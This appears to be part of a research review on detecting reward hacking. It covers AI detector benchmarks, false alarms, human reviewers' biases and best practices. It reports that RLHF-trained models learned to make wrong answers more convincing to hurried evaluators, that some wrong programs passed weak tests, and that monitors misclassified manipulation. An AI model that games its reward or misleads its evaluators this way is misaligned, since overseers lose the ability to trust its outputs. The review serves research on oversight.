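*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of exploits and clean outputs into one benchmark. It tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. It kept the original labels, which came from very different kinds of checking.

| How the original dataset checked its labels | Examples | Share |
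|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 2,146 | 43% |
| No separate check | 1,605 | 32% |
| Human review | 936 | 19% |
| Fixed rule | 334 | 7% |

The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962, which means it would give a randomly chosen exploit a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean example about 96% of the time. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 0.817.

The four strongest detectors with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the human-reviewed examples than on the rest. This may be because detectors agree less with people than with automatic labels, or because the human-reviewed examples were long transcripts of agents using tools, which may be harder to judge. GPT-5 Nano, however, was 9.4 points more accurate on the human-reviewed examples.

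Quan and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same examples as the AI detectors under the same conditions, so their results can't show whether people or detectors are better. A detector's score measures its agreement with the labels, so a detector that judges a mislabeled example correctly is marked wrong.

### False alarms

About half the benchmark's examples contained an exploit. The share can be far lower in real training, and then even a small error rate on clean outputs produces many false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean examples, the lowest rate of the six, and its overall accuracy implies that it caught about 89% of exploits.

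If a team ran it on 10,000 outputs, 100 of which contained an exploit, it would flag about 89 exploits and 218 clean outputs, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be right. GPT-5 Nano, which wrongly flagged 35.3% of clean examples, would produce about 3,500 false alarms.

Reviewers also report faults that aren't there. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly rated it worse than the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. A poor first impression apparently led them to see other faults. A reader who dislikes a new model's tone could likewise see factual errors that aren't there.

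### Discovering an exploit without a description

No one appears to have published an experiment in which researchers planted an exploit, gave people the outputs without telling them what it was, and counted how many found it. The CHERRL researchers tried this only with AI agents in place of people. Case histories are a poor substitute because they rarely record how many people read the outputs and noticed nothing. Ziegler and colleagues are unusual in reporting that they failed to detect that some labelers were mainly checking whether a summary copied its source.

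An experiment with AI monitors suggests one way reviewers can fail to discover exploits. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) used an environment where both exploits and honest failures could leave an agent's score higher than its real progress justified. When nobody had told a capable monitor about an exploit, its account of what the agent did was usually accurate, but it seldom classed the action as manipulation. This was so even when the instructions defined manipulation by its effect on the score. A smaller monitor reliably flagged the same exploit but gave false reasons.

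A reviewer can therefore notice a behavior without recognizing that it is an exploit. This can happen to people too, as when OpenAI's testers sensed a change in GPT-4o's tone but didn't identify the flattery. However, the experiment covered one environment with small agents, and human readers might do better or worse.

A similar experiment with people would be fairly simple. Some readers would get answers from a run with a planted exploit, others would get answers from a clean run, and all would write down anything that seemed wrong. The first group would show how often people find the exploit, and the second how often they report one that isn't there.

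### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether style affects people's ability to find errors. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, and used hidden instructions to make some answers cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

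| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the differences between their own three figures could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that. The researchers were not neutral judges, because they knew what they were testing and could recognize the style from the text.

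Cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers nevertheless trusted them least.

More assertive answers also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may have raised the ratings, or better answers may tend to sound more confident. If assertiveness did raise the ratings, training on them would make a model sound more certain whether or not it was right.

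### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how reliably people judge model outputs. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it.

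The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. They earned more for correct judgments. The researchers trained two policies for the passage questions. One used a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

| Task | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
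|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' real accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, evaluators judged the trained model's outputs less accurately than chance.

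The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on both models' answers to passage questions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the other model's). Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators became less accurate, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

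Evaluators' comments gave some reasons. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be fooled in the same way.

Other researchers later examined the code and reran the passage experiment with the general reward model. The reward and accuracy curves looked reasonable, but the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. This led them to discover that the program had cut each passage to about 480 tokens, so the model could rarely have known the right answer. The reward model received none of the passage. Training therefore had little way to reward correct arguments over merely persuasive ones.

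They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a policy that could handle longer texts, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was considerably lower, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore mattered a lot, but it may not fully explain the original result.

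The original team replied that many training programs cut long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long document. People do face that situation, but the paper mentioned neither choice and presented its training as a standard pipeline, so the critics' objection to that description is convincing.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. They found that the program had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but doubted that this explained most of the programming result. They also accepted that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people.

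The human results are good evidence that a trained model's wrong answers can fool hurried readers, but only weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. The readers had three minutes, which is far too short to read a 5,000-token passage, so a developer with an hour and the full source might do much better.

### Missing cases and hindsight

An exploit becomes a published case only if someone finds it. Suppose training runs contain 100 exploits, of which reviewers find 20 by reading samples, metrics reveal another 20, and 60 go unnoticed. If all 40 discovered exploits were published, reading would appear to catch half of all exploits instead of a fifth, and so would metrics. A paper about an exploit is also more persuasive if it can print a striking example, which probably favors cases where reading worked.

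False alarms are even less likely to be published. The GPT-4o testers' unease became well known only because the update went wrong.

Hindsight also makes exploits look easier to find than they were. Once you know that a policy earned extra reward for saying "feel free", the phrase stands out in the samples. Hosking and colleagues measured a related effect. One group of crowdworkers checked answers for a list of errors before rating their overall quality, while another group only rated quality. The first group's quality ratings were more strongly related to almost every listed error. A checklist therefore changes what readers consider important, and a reader who already knows the exploit is in a similar position, with one error to look for.

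### When counting works better than reading

A person who compares two summaries can't tell how much of their preference comes from length. Stiennon and colleagues could estimate this because they had thousands of comparisons. Adjusting for length lowered their models' win rates against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, leaving the largest model at about 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over the imitation model. Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length and found a much stronger effect.

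Tests can also find errors that careful readers miss. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators typically wrote a few simple tests for each program. The programming reward was similarly weak, because it only required a program to pass the two easiest tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but an evaluator could reject it more easily because its error was in a short, clearly separated function.

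In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, fixed rules also detected known exploits best. Confident wording can't change a rule's result, but a person or model must notice an exploit before anyone can write a rule for it.

### Practices that make reading more reliable

The CHERRL raters did not know which stage of training an answer came from, and the evaluators in the RLHF experiment did not know which model had written each answer. Neither study measured how much this blinding helped, but first impressions affected crowdworkers' other judgments, which is a good reason to blind reviewers.

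A team can test a vague suspicion about a new model by mixing its outputs with the old model's, hiding which model wrote each one, and asking the reader to identify the new ones. If each of 20 outputs is equally likely to come from either model, a reader who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. A high score shows that the reader has noticed a real difference, though the difference may be harmless.

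The improvement between 2019 and 2020 is the best evidence that training reviewers and discussing their mistakes helps, although several other things also changed. Stiennon and colleagues gave each labeler some questions from a shared pool, which revealed who disagreed with the others. In most batches, they also included comparisons between the imitation model's summaries and human-written ones, to detect whether the labelers' standards were shifting. The results stayed roughly constant.

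Calibration teaches labelers to share the researchers' standards, including any mistaken ones. Dropping the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate.

Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labelers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent of one another, agreement would have risen to about 81%. The shortfall suggests that labelers often disagreed with the researchers about the same summaries, and adding more labelers can't remove a disagreement they share.

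The researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison and 65% to 80% of the time without discussion. But discussion can persuade someone to abandon a correct judgment, so reviewers should record their own view before hearing anyone else's.

Reviewers can test an impression by counting, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they measured how many summary sentences were copied straight from the source. Counting can also correct a reviewer's explanation. The researchers who reran the passage experiment saw their model repeat one letter, and they found that the model from which RLHF had started already answered B 88.5% of the time. Without that check, they might have blamed RLHF for the habit.
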